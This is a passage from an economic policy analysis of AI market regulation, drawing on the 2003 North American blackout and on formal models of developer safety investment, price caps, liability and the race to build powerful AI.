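Britain had put its reactors and its grid in separate companies and exposed the reactors to competition earlier and more completely than most countries, yet its reactors were slightly less reliable than those of France's dominant state-owned company. This may be partly because Britain mostly used gas-cooled reactors of an unusual design. Reliability can also improve without private ownership. Benson cites a study of India, where some states moved their coal-fired power stations into separate companies that the state still owned, and unplanned outages fell by 25 per cent.

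### Power cuts after separation

New Zealand provides the best evidence on local networks. In 1998 it forced the companies that delivered electricity to homes to give up either their wires or their generating and retail businesses. Nillesen and Pollitt (2008), in *Ownership unbundling in electricity distribution*, found that the split failed to increase competition, its main aim, but lowered costs and improved service quality. Nepal, Carvalho and Foster (2016) later found that it made power cuts shorter and less frequent, though the networks lost as much electricity as before.

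Because the law applied to every company at once, New Zealand had no unseparated networks for comparison, and other changes could have contributed. Regulators can also reduce power cuts without splitting up companies. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (2024) found that in Latin America and the Caribbean, the duration of outages fell by 40 per cent and their frequency by 45 per cent after regulators introduced financial incentives for quality.

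Customers notice fewer power cuts, just as they notice faster broadband. Precautions that customers don't see mattered more in the worst blackout in American history.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the power failed across parts of eight north-eastern and midwestern US states and Ontario. About 50 million people lived in the affected area, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some American customers had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

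The 2003 blackout began in the Ohio territory of FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced it to failures in four areas.

| Finding | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | FirstEnergy had not properly studied how vulnerable its network was to low voltage. |
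| Awareness of the situation | Its alarm software failed, and for over an hour its operators did not realise this. |
| Tree trimming | Three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. |
| Support from the regional coordinator | The Midwest's independent system operator lacked working tools and some live data, so it could not warn FirstEnergy in time. |

As each line failed, its electricity moved to other lines and overloaded them. Once the overload spread beyond Ohio, protective equipment disconnected lines and power stations across the region within minutes. FirstEnergy could have prevented this by cutting off some customers around Cleveland, but its operators did not know they were in an emergency.

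FirstEnergy owned both power stations and lines and was responsible for maintaining the lines, so separation did not cause the overgrown trees or the broken alarm. But divided responsibility made the problem harder to contain. FirstEnergy's operators controlled the lines, while the independent system operator watched over the wider region. That system operator had no adequate joint procedure with its neighbour for dealing with trouble near their boundary.

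The blackout also shows how weak a company's incentive to prevent harm can be when most of that harm falls on others. FirstEnergy saved a little money by trimming fewer trees, and most of the people who lost power were other companies' customers. The task force reported estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost in the United States alone. A reactor owner has a stronger incentive to do maintenance, because skipping it puts the owner's own sales at risk.

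Competition may also have contributed indirectly, by discouraging generators from supplying reactive power, which keeps up the voltage on a network. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists a shortage of reactive power among the causes. A generator that supplies more of it may have less ordinary electricity to sell, so an independent generator has little reason to provide it unless somebody pays for it or requires it. Similarly, an AI developer has little reason to do safety research that no customer would buy, unless somebody else funds it or requires it. The task force left the wider effect of competition on reliability to a separate study.

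### From voluntary to mandatory standards

The industry already had rules against much of what FirstEnergy did. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which utilities had founded after a 1965 blackout, wrote standards for operating the grid. But compliance was largely voluntary, and NERC could not fine a company that ignored the standards. It also depended on the industry for funding.

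The task force's leading recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with substantial penalties. Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*, which reproduces part of the official press release, adds that regulators were to approve a new way of funding NERC to make it independent of the companies it oversaw.

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for all companies in the industry, whether they owned power stations, wires or both. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first standards became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. NERC drafts the standards with help from the industry, but they take effect in the United States only if FERC approves them. FERC can also order NERC to address a problem. These powers make it harder for companies to write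 lenient rules for themselves.

The reform came nine years after FERC had opened the transmission lines, and in the meantime more and more companies shared a grid whose safety rules nobody could enforce. AI developers' safety plans are mostly voluntary today, so a government that mandated access or separation before making safety rules enforceable could leave a similar gap. Enforcement would also be harder in AI. An inspector could check whether a developer encrypts its weights or reports its incidents, much as one can measure the distance between a tree and a power line, but no comparable measurement can yet establish that a model is aligned.

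## Would a capped access price cut what a developer spends on safety?

Reactor owners maintain their plants partly to protect their sales, whereas an AI developer may spend on safety so that it can charge more. Businesses that build on its model lose money when it gives bad advice or insults a customer, so they should be willing to pay more for a model that does so less often. A cap on the access price could stop the developer from charging that extra amount.

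In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) calculates how large the payment would be and how much safety work it would fund. Tsoy does not analyse price caps, but adding one to the analysis is easy, and it leads the developer to spend less on safety. Whether the finished products become less safe depends mainly on whether downstream firms can do the missing work themselves.

### How a safer model earns its developer money

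Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety work to do on its model.
2. Each agency separately negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each agency decides how much safety work to add for its own use.
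4. The agencies compete for customers.

The fee splits the agency's gain from using the model, after allowing for accidents and the agency's own safety spending. If that gain is €100,000 and the developer's bargaining power is 0.6, the developer gets €60,000 on top of its running costs.

In the basic version of the model, an accident costs the developer nothing and the developer has no reputation to protect, so its only return on safety comes through the fee. A safer AI model is worth more to each agency because it reduces the agency's accidents or safety work, and the developer collects 60 per cent of the increase in value. The developer cannot insist on recovering its costs, because it has already spent the money when negotiations start.

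This return is too small from the industry's point of view. The developer's work helps every agency, so together they would pay for more of it, but each one negotiates alone and leaves the developer with only part of the benefit. By contrast, agencies generally do more safety work of their own than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals.

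To put this in symbols, let *n* be the developer's level of safety work and *k* the amount that each firm adds. Tsoy measures both by the quantity of data used for safety training. Total safety is

*T* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the transferability of the developer's work, a number between 0 and 1. It is below 1 because general training data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own records. Accidents cost each firm *D*/*T*^*β*, where *D* is the cost when *T* is 1 and the learning exponent *β* measures how quickly more training reduces accidents. If a unit of work costs the firm *λ*, the firm keeps adding until total safety reaches

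*T*\* = (*βD*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

A firm whose supplier has already reached *T*\* adds nothing. Otherwise it fills the gap exactly, and each unit that the developer contributes to *T* saves every firm *λ*. With *m* firms and bargaining power *φ*, the developer therefore collects *mφλn*^*ρ* for its safety work. If its own unit cost is *λ*ₚ, its best choice while the firms are still adding something is

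*n* = (*mφρλ*/*λ*ₚ)^(1/(1−*ρ*)).

### When a cap halves the developer's share

A price cap lets the developer keep less of what its AI model is worth to customers, so the simplest way to represent a cap in Tsoy's model is to reduce *φ*. This is an application of Tsoy's model, not one of its results.

Suppose there are ten firms, they pay by subscription, transferability is 0.5, and a unit of safety work costs everyone 1. A model with no extra safety work has a safety level of *n* = 1. With bargaining power of 0.6, the developer collects 6√*n* and spends *n* − 1 on safety, so its best choice is *n* = 9. A cap that halves its bargaining power to 0.3 reduces what it collects to 3√*n* and lowers its best choice to *n* = 2.25. Its safety spending therefore falls from 8 to 1.25.

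The effect on total safety depends on how much safety the firms want. The table gives results for firms that want a level of 5 and for firms that want only 2, with a learning exponent of 1. It also includes a fee that does not vary with the model's safety.

| Total safety firms want | Developer's bargaining power | Developer's level | Each firm adds | Total safety | Total cost of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
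| 5 | 0.6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 36.25 |
| 5 | Fixed fee | 1 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5.24 | 0 | 2.29 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.25 |
| 2 | Fixed fee | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

When firms want a safety level of 5, the cap makes safety more expensive without making the products less safe, because ten firms each do work that the developer could have done once for all of them. The cheapest way to reach 5 is for the developer to do all the work, at a cost of 24, but even an uncapped developer with bargaining power of 0.6 does much less than that. The firms may still prefer the cap, because the lower fee can save them more than the extra work costs.

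When firms want total safety of only 2, the uncapped developer does more safety work than any single firm would. Its work at level 4 already provides the 2 they want, so they stop doing their own. The developer continues to level 5.24 because more work would still prevent some accidents at all ten firms, and it collects 60 per cent of what each firm saves. With the cap, it stops at level 2.25, which provides less than 2, and the firms make up the difference. Total safety is then an eighth lower than without the cap, and accidents are about 14 per cent higher.

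Tsoy finds that charging by the token, as developers often do, gives them less reason to invest than charging a subscription does. A token fee raises the cost of serving each additional customer, so the firm buying access loses sales to its rivals as well as paying the fee, and it resists a high fee more strongly. If the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, the developer with bargaining power of 0.6 would choose a level of about 5.9 under token fees, instead of 9.

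### A fee that ignores safety

A regulator would probably set the cap in dollars rather than as a percentage of what customers gain, because a percentage would require estimating that gain for every customer. If customers would pay the capped price without any extra safety work, the developer earns nothing more by doing that work and spends nothing on it. The firms then have to do all of the work themselves, which costs 40 in the example when they want 5.

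A higher cap would leave the developer some incentive. At level 9, its safety work has raised each firm's fee by 1.2. If the cap allowed a rise of only 0.6, the developer would stop at level 4, where the fee reaches the cap. The cost-based rents for American telephone lines were closer to a price in dollars than to a share of the customer's gain.

The developer's incentive to invest in safety depends on how much the fee rises when its model becomes safer, so two rules that cost it the same revenue can affect that incentive very differently. A rule that took a fixed sum off every negotiated fee would leave the incentive intact, as long as the developer stayed in business, but a single maximum price for safe and unsafe models would remove it.

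### More customers, but smaller ones

An access obligation could also raise the developer's return on safety by bringing it new customers, because firms it had previously refused to serve would now pay for part of its safety work. In the formula, bargaining power matters only in combination with the number of firms. Twenty firms and bargaining power of 0.3 give the same result as ten firms and 0.6, so the developer goes back to level 9.

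But if the new firms sell to the same consumers as the old ones, each firm has a smaller business and gains less from preventing accidents. Suppose again that the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical. Doubling the number of firms from ten to 20 lowers the total safety they want from 5 to about 3.8. The developer does more safety work than it did under the cap with ten firms, yet the finished products are less safe. Tsoy finds that adding firms tends to reduce total safety when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. Once there are enough firms, the developer does all the safety work, and adding customers only increases its return.

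Customers in a different industry should be better for safety, because a hospital that uses the model pays the developer another fee without taking bookings from the travel agencies. Access rules that open new markets are therefore more promising than rules that add competitors to a crowded one, at least if the hospital values the same safety work as the agencies.

### Why weak safety rules backfire in another model

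A government that capped the access price might try to replace the lost incentive with a minimum safety standard. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak standard that applies only to downstream firms can make the finished product less safe than no standard would.

One developer and one downstream firm agree on how to split the revenue before either does any safety work. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, and the firm adds more. Revenue rises in proportion to the final safety level, while each party's cost rises with the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue evenly and have equal costs, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50.

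Now a regulator requires the firm's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the level it had reached voluntarily. The developer stops contributing because the firm must meet the standard anyway, so the firm has to add the whole 0.49 itself. The firm complies because it still makes a tiny profit and would earn nothing if it left the market. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the firm loses nearly all of its profit. With an even split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, so a badly chosen one could cut safety by almost a quarter.

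In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a standard for downstream firms either changes nothing or raises safety, and it never reduces the developer's investment. The results differ because of two assumptions.

One difference between the models is what the downstream firm does without a standard. In Tsoy's model, the firm has a safety target and fills whatever gap the developer leaves, so a standard below that target doesn't require it to do more. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the firm without a standard adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, so a developer that does less gets a less safe product and less revenue. A standard makes the firm fill the gap, which lets the developer shift work onto it.

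The models also make different assumptions about when the parties agree on money. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split in advance, so the developer keeps its share even if it leaves more of the safety work to the downstream firm. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates afterwards, and a firm with more work left to do will pay a lower fee. A regulated access price resembles the fixed split because customers cannot bargain it down when the developer does less safety work. A government that combines a price cap with a weak standard for downstream firms should therefore take seriously the finding that such a standard can backfire, even if it finds Tsoy's account of ordinary negotiations more realistic.

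Laufer and colleagues find that weak standards backfire over a narrower range when the developer gets a smaller share of the revenue, since it then gains less from a sale that someone else has made possible. Without any standard, cutting the developer's share from 0.6 to 0.3 would halve its safety work from 0.30 to 0.15, but the downstream firm would raise its own from 0.20 to 0.35, so the product's total safety would stay at 0.50. The work shifts as it does in Tsoy's example, but the total stays the same only because the developer and the firm have equal costs. If safety work cost the developer half as much as the firm, the same cut would lower the total from 0.80 to 0.65.

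Both papers favour putting requirements on the developer as well. In one example from Laufer and colleagues, the regulator requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the firm to reach 1. Safety doubles and both companies earn more, because each benefits from the other's safety work but could not previously rely on a promise to do it. In Tsoy's model, a standard for the developer never lowers total safety, though a strict one may drive the developer out of the market, and a price cap makes that more likely. In the example with bargaining power of 0.3, a requirement to reach level 9 would cost the developer 8 and bring in only 6 in extra fees, so it would comply only if the rest of its business made up the difference.

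### When customers cannot repair the model

The result in Tsoy's model that total safety stays at 5 assumes that downstream firms can fill the gap. A firm with only the right to send queries can filter the answers or have an employee check them, but it cannot retrain the model and may not know what needs fixing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use a system, but may be unaware of weaknesses found earlier in the supply chain. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for AI developers, says that start-ups and other small companies have little ability to test or fix the model underneath their products.

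If the firms can do no safety work themselves, all of the safety comes from the developer. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, including a learning exponent of 1, the uncapped developer does more than before because its customers have no alternative. Total safety reaches 4.2 when the firms want 5. Halving the developer's bargaining power reduces this to 3.3. Safety falls by about 21 per cent however much the firms want, and accidents rise by 26 per cent. Under a fixed fee, the developer leaves the model as it is, at level 1. A cap is therefore most dangerous when combined with the most limited form of access, which is also the form that gives the developer the most control over misuse.

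Tsoy deliberately limits the model to everyday errors, such as toxic language and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. A customer such as a travel agency will not pay extra for precautions against stolen weights or other customers' misuse, so these precautions earn the developer no extra revenue that a price cap could reduce. A cap could still reduce the profits from which a developer might choose to fund them. It could also make the public somewhat less safe by reducing spending on training a model to refuse misconduct, which protects the public as well as the agency's reputation.

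Tsoy's main measure of welfare similarly adds up consumers' benefits and companies' profits without subtracting the harm that accidents do to consumers. Including this harm, as an appendix does, could raise the best level of safety work or, surprisingly, lower it. It could lower it because safer models are cheaper to use, so firms sell more, and more sales mean more of the accidents that no amount of training would prevent. This argument is reasonable for bad travel advice but a poor guide to disasters, where the harm to outsiders is far larger than any change in sales.

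The model also has just one developer. Tsoy argues that adding others would lower fees but not change safety spending, because a rival's offer would reduce what the developer can charge by a fixed amount, and a safer AI model would still earn the same premium. Competition could therefore bring prices down with less damage to safety than a cap. However, the argument only holds if something discourages firms from switching developers. Otherwise, the developers would undercut one another until none made a profit. The argument also leaves out any race between developers and any hazard they share. If firms moved to a free open-weight model, they would lose the benefit of the developer's extra work, and total safety in the lower example would drop from 2.29 to 2.

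Finally, Tsoy assumes that the model gives each firm only a modest cost advantage. Governments are most likely to mandate access to a model that firms cannot do without, and Tsoy accepts that the developer would behave differently in that case. The numbers in the example are also invented, so it shows the direction of a cap's effect but not its size. Nobody has measured how much more businesses pay for a safer model or how well a developer's safety work transfers to their products.

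### Would making the developer liable help?

Tsoy's appendix on liability finds that making the developer pay directly for accidents may achieve less than one would expect. If a court moves half of an agency's accident costs to the developer, the developer raises its fee by the same amount and both invest as before. Liability for harm that nobody previously paid for does encourage safety work, because it makes accidents more expensive. But it also makes the business less profitable, which weakens the effect if much of the harm is unavoidable.

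A binding price cap changes the first of these results, because the developer can no longer pass the cost on. Suppose the fee is fixed and the firms cannot repair the model. A developer that bears 30 per cent of the accident losses has the same incentive to prevent them as one that collects 30 per cent of the savings through its fee, so total safety reaches 3.3 rather than 1. Full liability would raise it to 5. Liability can therefore replace the incentive that the cap removes, but only for losses that end up in court and up to what the developer is worth.

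A duty to serve at a fixed price could also leave a liable developer paying for accidents that its customers had little reason to avoid. In Tsoy's analysis, a liable developer wants its customers to be careful, so it negotiates over their safety work as well as the fee. A developer with a duty to serve might not be allowed to insist on that work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law for the general rule that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that bears none of the cost will tend to do too little.

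Developers often use contracts to disclaim responsibility and leave it with the smaller companies they supply, according to the Future of Life Institute. In a free negotiation, a customer that takes on this risk should pay a lower fee. If a cap already held the price below that fee, the developer could disclaim liability without lowering its price. A regulator that capped the price but ignored the rest of the contract would leave the developer with no reward for safety and no penalty for accidents.

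European law will soon make such disclaimers less useful against injured people. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the EU's revised rules hold the maker of a defective component liable along with the maker of the finished product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the rules cover software and do not require the victim to prove negligence. A developer whose faulty model goes into another company's product could therefore face a claim from someone it has never dealt with. Member states must adopt the rules by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

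Whether Europe will go further is uncertain. The European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while the centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a framework would cover some of the harm to outsiders that no customer pays extra to prevent.

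In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would make developers liable for defective design and for failing to warn of dangers, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Under that bill, a company that deploys a model could ask to be dropped from a case if the developer is available and able to pay (National Law Review, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*). The deploying company would remain liable for misusing the model or altering it without permission.

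That division suits firms that can only send queries, since they control little of what goes wrong. It works less well for firms with a right to fine-tune, because they can make the model safer themselves and have less reason to do so if the developer always pays for accidents.

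## Would more developers, or shared discoveries, slow the race or speed it up?

Tsoy's model leaves out both the race between developers and the possibility of a catastrophe that harms them all. A horizontal break-up would add competitors to this race, while mandated access could mean that developers lose less by coming second.

In most models of the race, with one exception, more developers make it more dangerous. Sharing slows the race if it narrows the gap between winning and losing, but the right to buy answers from a rival's AI model may narrow it very little.

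### Why teams cut corners to finish first

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and another team's success is worth 1 − *e*. The variable *e*, called enmity, is 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster and 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins.

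Suppose that no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. But it also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if it wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. Teams therefore cut safety until *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Extra teams don't make cutting corners any more useful for winning. They make it cheaper, because a team that seldom wins seldom suffers from its own carelessness. Halving the enmity would make two teams completely safe and lower the risk with five to 60 per cent.

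If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is then Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of its lead, so a team with a larger lead can be more careful. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which adding teams lowers the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does, only weak teams take risks. A weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With *µ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

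### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A developer that uses chips and researchers for safety has fewer left for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A horizontal break-up would create a similar starting point, because it divides one developer's chips and staff among its successors.

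They also identify a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI in markets below that size and to lose on average in larger ones, but they race even when they expect to lose. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

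Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can spend them on safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. An access price that left developers with less money could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry and lower it in a fragmented one. Whether today's industry is above or below the critical size depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can measure.

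The effect of adding a competitor also depends on who that competitor is. The University of Chicago reports that a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

An earlier paper by Polborn, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reaches a different conclusion about the number of developers. It assumes that looser restrictions make a developer's technology stronger but riskier, that every developer uses its technology, and that the least restrained one determines the chance of catastrophe. In this model, a single developer is safer than two, but adding more after the second tends to reduce recklessness, because slightly loosening restrictions is then less likely to decide who wins.

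In Polborn's formula, the pull towards recklessness is proportional to

(*N* − 1)*v*/(*N*² + *Nv*),

where *N* is the number of players and *v* is what victory is worth to the most reckless one, relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If *v* is 0.5, the result is 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.073 for five. Two players are the worst case as long as *v* is below 1. If the most reckless player values victory more than it fears catastrophe, three are worse than two.

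The two results differ mainly because of who can cause the disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness is dangerous only if the team wins, so extra rivals make each team less concerned about its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a careless loser can destroy everyone, including itself. That assumption seems closer to an industry in which several developers run powerful models at once. But Polborn varies the number of players while keeping the most reckless one the same. A newcomer could be more reckless than anyone already in the race, and the others would then loosen their restrictions to keep up.

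### What a month's delay costs a racing developer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much safer a delay must make the world before a developer will accept it. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its compute to spend on capability research. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before AI reaches each new level of capability.

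Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay reduces *H*. In Gan's main scenario, *V* is larger when developers are moving faster. Developers therefore slow down until *V* falls to match what they lose by waiting another month.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main scenario |
|---|---|---|
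| *N* | Number of developers | 3 |
| *r* | Loss from receiving profits a month later | 0.25% |
| *κ* | Advantage from a month's head start, which multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^*κ* | 0.075 |
| *Π* | Prize for winning commercial leadership | 3*B* |
| *B* | Value of the business that each developer keeps, win or lose, if there is no catastrophe | – |
| *π* | Prize as a share of the industry's total value, *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) | 0.5 |

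Suppose that one of *N* equal developers arrives a month later. Its own models account for only one *N*th of the danger, so the delay reduces the industry's hazard by *V*/*N*. The developer loses *r* because its profits come later. Its chance of winning also falls by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by everything the developer expects to earn, *Π*/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. The developer stops slowing down when the benefit equals the cost:

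*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition for a racing developer:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

For three developers, *Nr* is 0.75 per cent and the contest for the prize adds 7.5 per cent, so a developer would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by about 8.3 per cent. If a common rule slowed all three together, none would lose ground to a rival and each would benefit from the whole reduction. They would then accept the delay if it reduced the hazard by 0.25 per cent, one thirty-third as much.

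| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

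These probabilities depend on assumed inputs and are not estimates of the actual risk. Gan took the 18 months, the three developers and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The figures for other numbers of developers follow from those inputs. If the starting probability is 25 per cent instead of 75, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If it is below about 12 per cent, no value of *κ* fits the assumed speed.

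In the table, safety work also stays at 5 per cent of compute. When Gan raises it to 25 per cent for every developer, the risk for three racing developers falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, partly because they respond by doing more capability research. Under a common rule, the same safety share brings the risk down to 4.1 per cent. A regulator that made developers do more safety work would therefore achieve less if it left them racing.

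Gan assumes in the main results that another developer adds no danger by itself, so four developers are no more dangerous than three at the same speed. If each developer instead has a fixed hazard of its own, the required value of a month is 7.5 per cent with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Each developer may therefore slow down once there are more than three, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value. The total risk still rises with each added developer up to five, the largest number Gan tried, because there are more developers that could cause a catastrophe.

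In Gan's model, the shared hazard gives developers at least some reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead presents a model in which making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race, because the catastrophe reduces every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

### Making second place less costly

Mandated access could lower *π* by limiting what the winner earns from its lead. When Gan reduces *π* from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves *κ* unchanged, the required value of a month falls to 4.5 per cent. Developers cut their research from 50 to about 8 per cent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 48.7 per cent. But this takes a large change in the market, because with three developers, halving the prize's share of the industry's value means cutting the prize itself by two thirds, from three times *B*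 to *B*.

The result also depends on which profits the remedy reduces. Gan does not model access prices, but one can apply the formula to them. A price cap that lowered the prize and the ordinary business by the same proportion would leave *π* at 0.5 and the speed of the race unchanged. A cap that cut *B* by two thirds and left the prize alone would raise *π* to 0.75. Developers would then spend 95 per cent of their compute on research, and the risk would rise to 81 per cent. Capping the price of older models while leaving the newest one unregulated could have this effect, because it would reduce what developers stand to lose without reducing the prize.

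The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar role to enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use it to study a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the winner donates a fraction *τ*, enmity falls to

*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*),

where *d* is 0 if firms value the donation as much as winning and 1 if it is worth no more to them than a disaster. Suppose that the winner donates half and *d* is 0.4. Enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and with two firms that know each other's capabilities and *µ* at 1, the risk falls from 67 to 49 per cent.

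If *d* is 1, the donation changes nothing. Taking money from the winner slows this race only if the losers get something they value in return. By that reasoning, giving losing developers a right to build on the winner's model should do more for safety than giving travel agencies a discount. Gan's developers would slow down even if nobody in the race received the money, because each has its own business to protect. In both models, how fast developers race depends on how much better it is to win than to lose, compared with what a catastrophe would destroy.

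Developers would also have to believe that the access right would still be enforced after one of them won the race. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits might become powerful enough to get out of its promise. Similarly, a regulator that had promised access to the winner's model could find the winner too powerful to compel.

### Sharing every discovery at once

Gan finds that complete sharing would be even more effective than a smaller prize. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from one shared frontier and nobody can get ahead. This removes *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* from the condition. One developer's research also speeds up everyone's progress and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the developer no longer ignores most of the hazard it creates. The condition becomes *V* = *r*, as under a common rule. Research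 falls to 0.06 per cent of compute and the risk to 6 per cent. Goldstein and Salib would see this outcome as a failure, because it comes from removing the reward for innovation.

Firms with ordinary paid access don't receive the developer's research findings. A right to send queries doesn't show a downstream firm how the developer trained the model or what the developer will try next, and a right to fine-tune reveals little more. Even when rivals get the weights of a finished model, the developer has already worked on it privately for months and may have started on a better one. Rivals can train their own models on the answers they buy, which helps them narrow the developer's lead but not eliminate it. Paid access might therefore slow the race by reducing the prize, but developers would still compete for the lead.

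Gan lists three ways in which real publication falls short of the ideal. The most obvious is delay. With *κ* at 0.075, a developer that published everything six months late would still have about 1.6 times the odds of each rival. Developers could also keep their most valuable research private, which would give them a reason to speed up again. And foreign rivals could read what domestic developers published without having to publish their own research. Gan's model leaves out how foreign rivals would respond and the danger that people might deliberately misuse what they read.

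Incomplete sharing could make the leader less careful. In the version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues where everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is how bad losing would be for it. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the risk is 60 per cent. If a one-off order to hand over its weights halves the lead, the risk rises to 80 per cent. If the order also halved *e*, the risk would stay at 60 per cent. Access therefore makes the leader safer only if it reduces *e* by a larger proportion than it narrows the lead. Continuous sharing avoids this problem because a developer cannot get ahead by neglecting safety.

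Developers would still race if they shared only safety findings, but the sharing should reduce the risk. If it made safety research 25 per cent more productive and developers kept to the same speed, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Developers would speed up somewhat, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent, about three quarters of that reduction.

### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival to go first

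A developer also has to decide when to release a model it has trained. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can either release their AI now or spend a period testing it. Testing gives an imperfect indication of whether the AI is safe. The firm finds out for certain once it releases the AI, and can then withdraw an unsafe product, but the product may already have done serious harm. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market.

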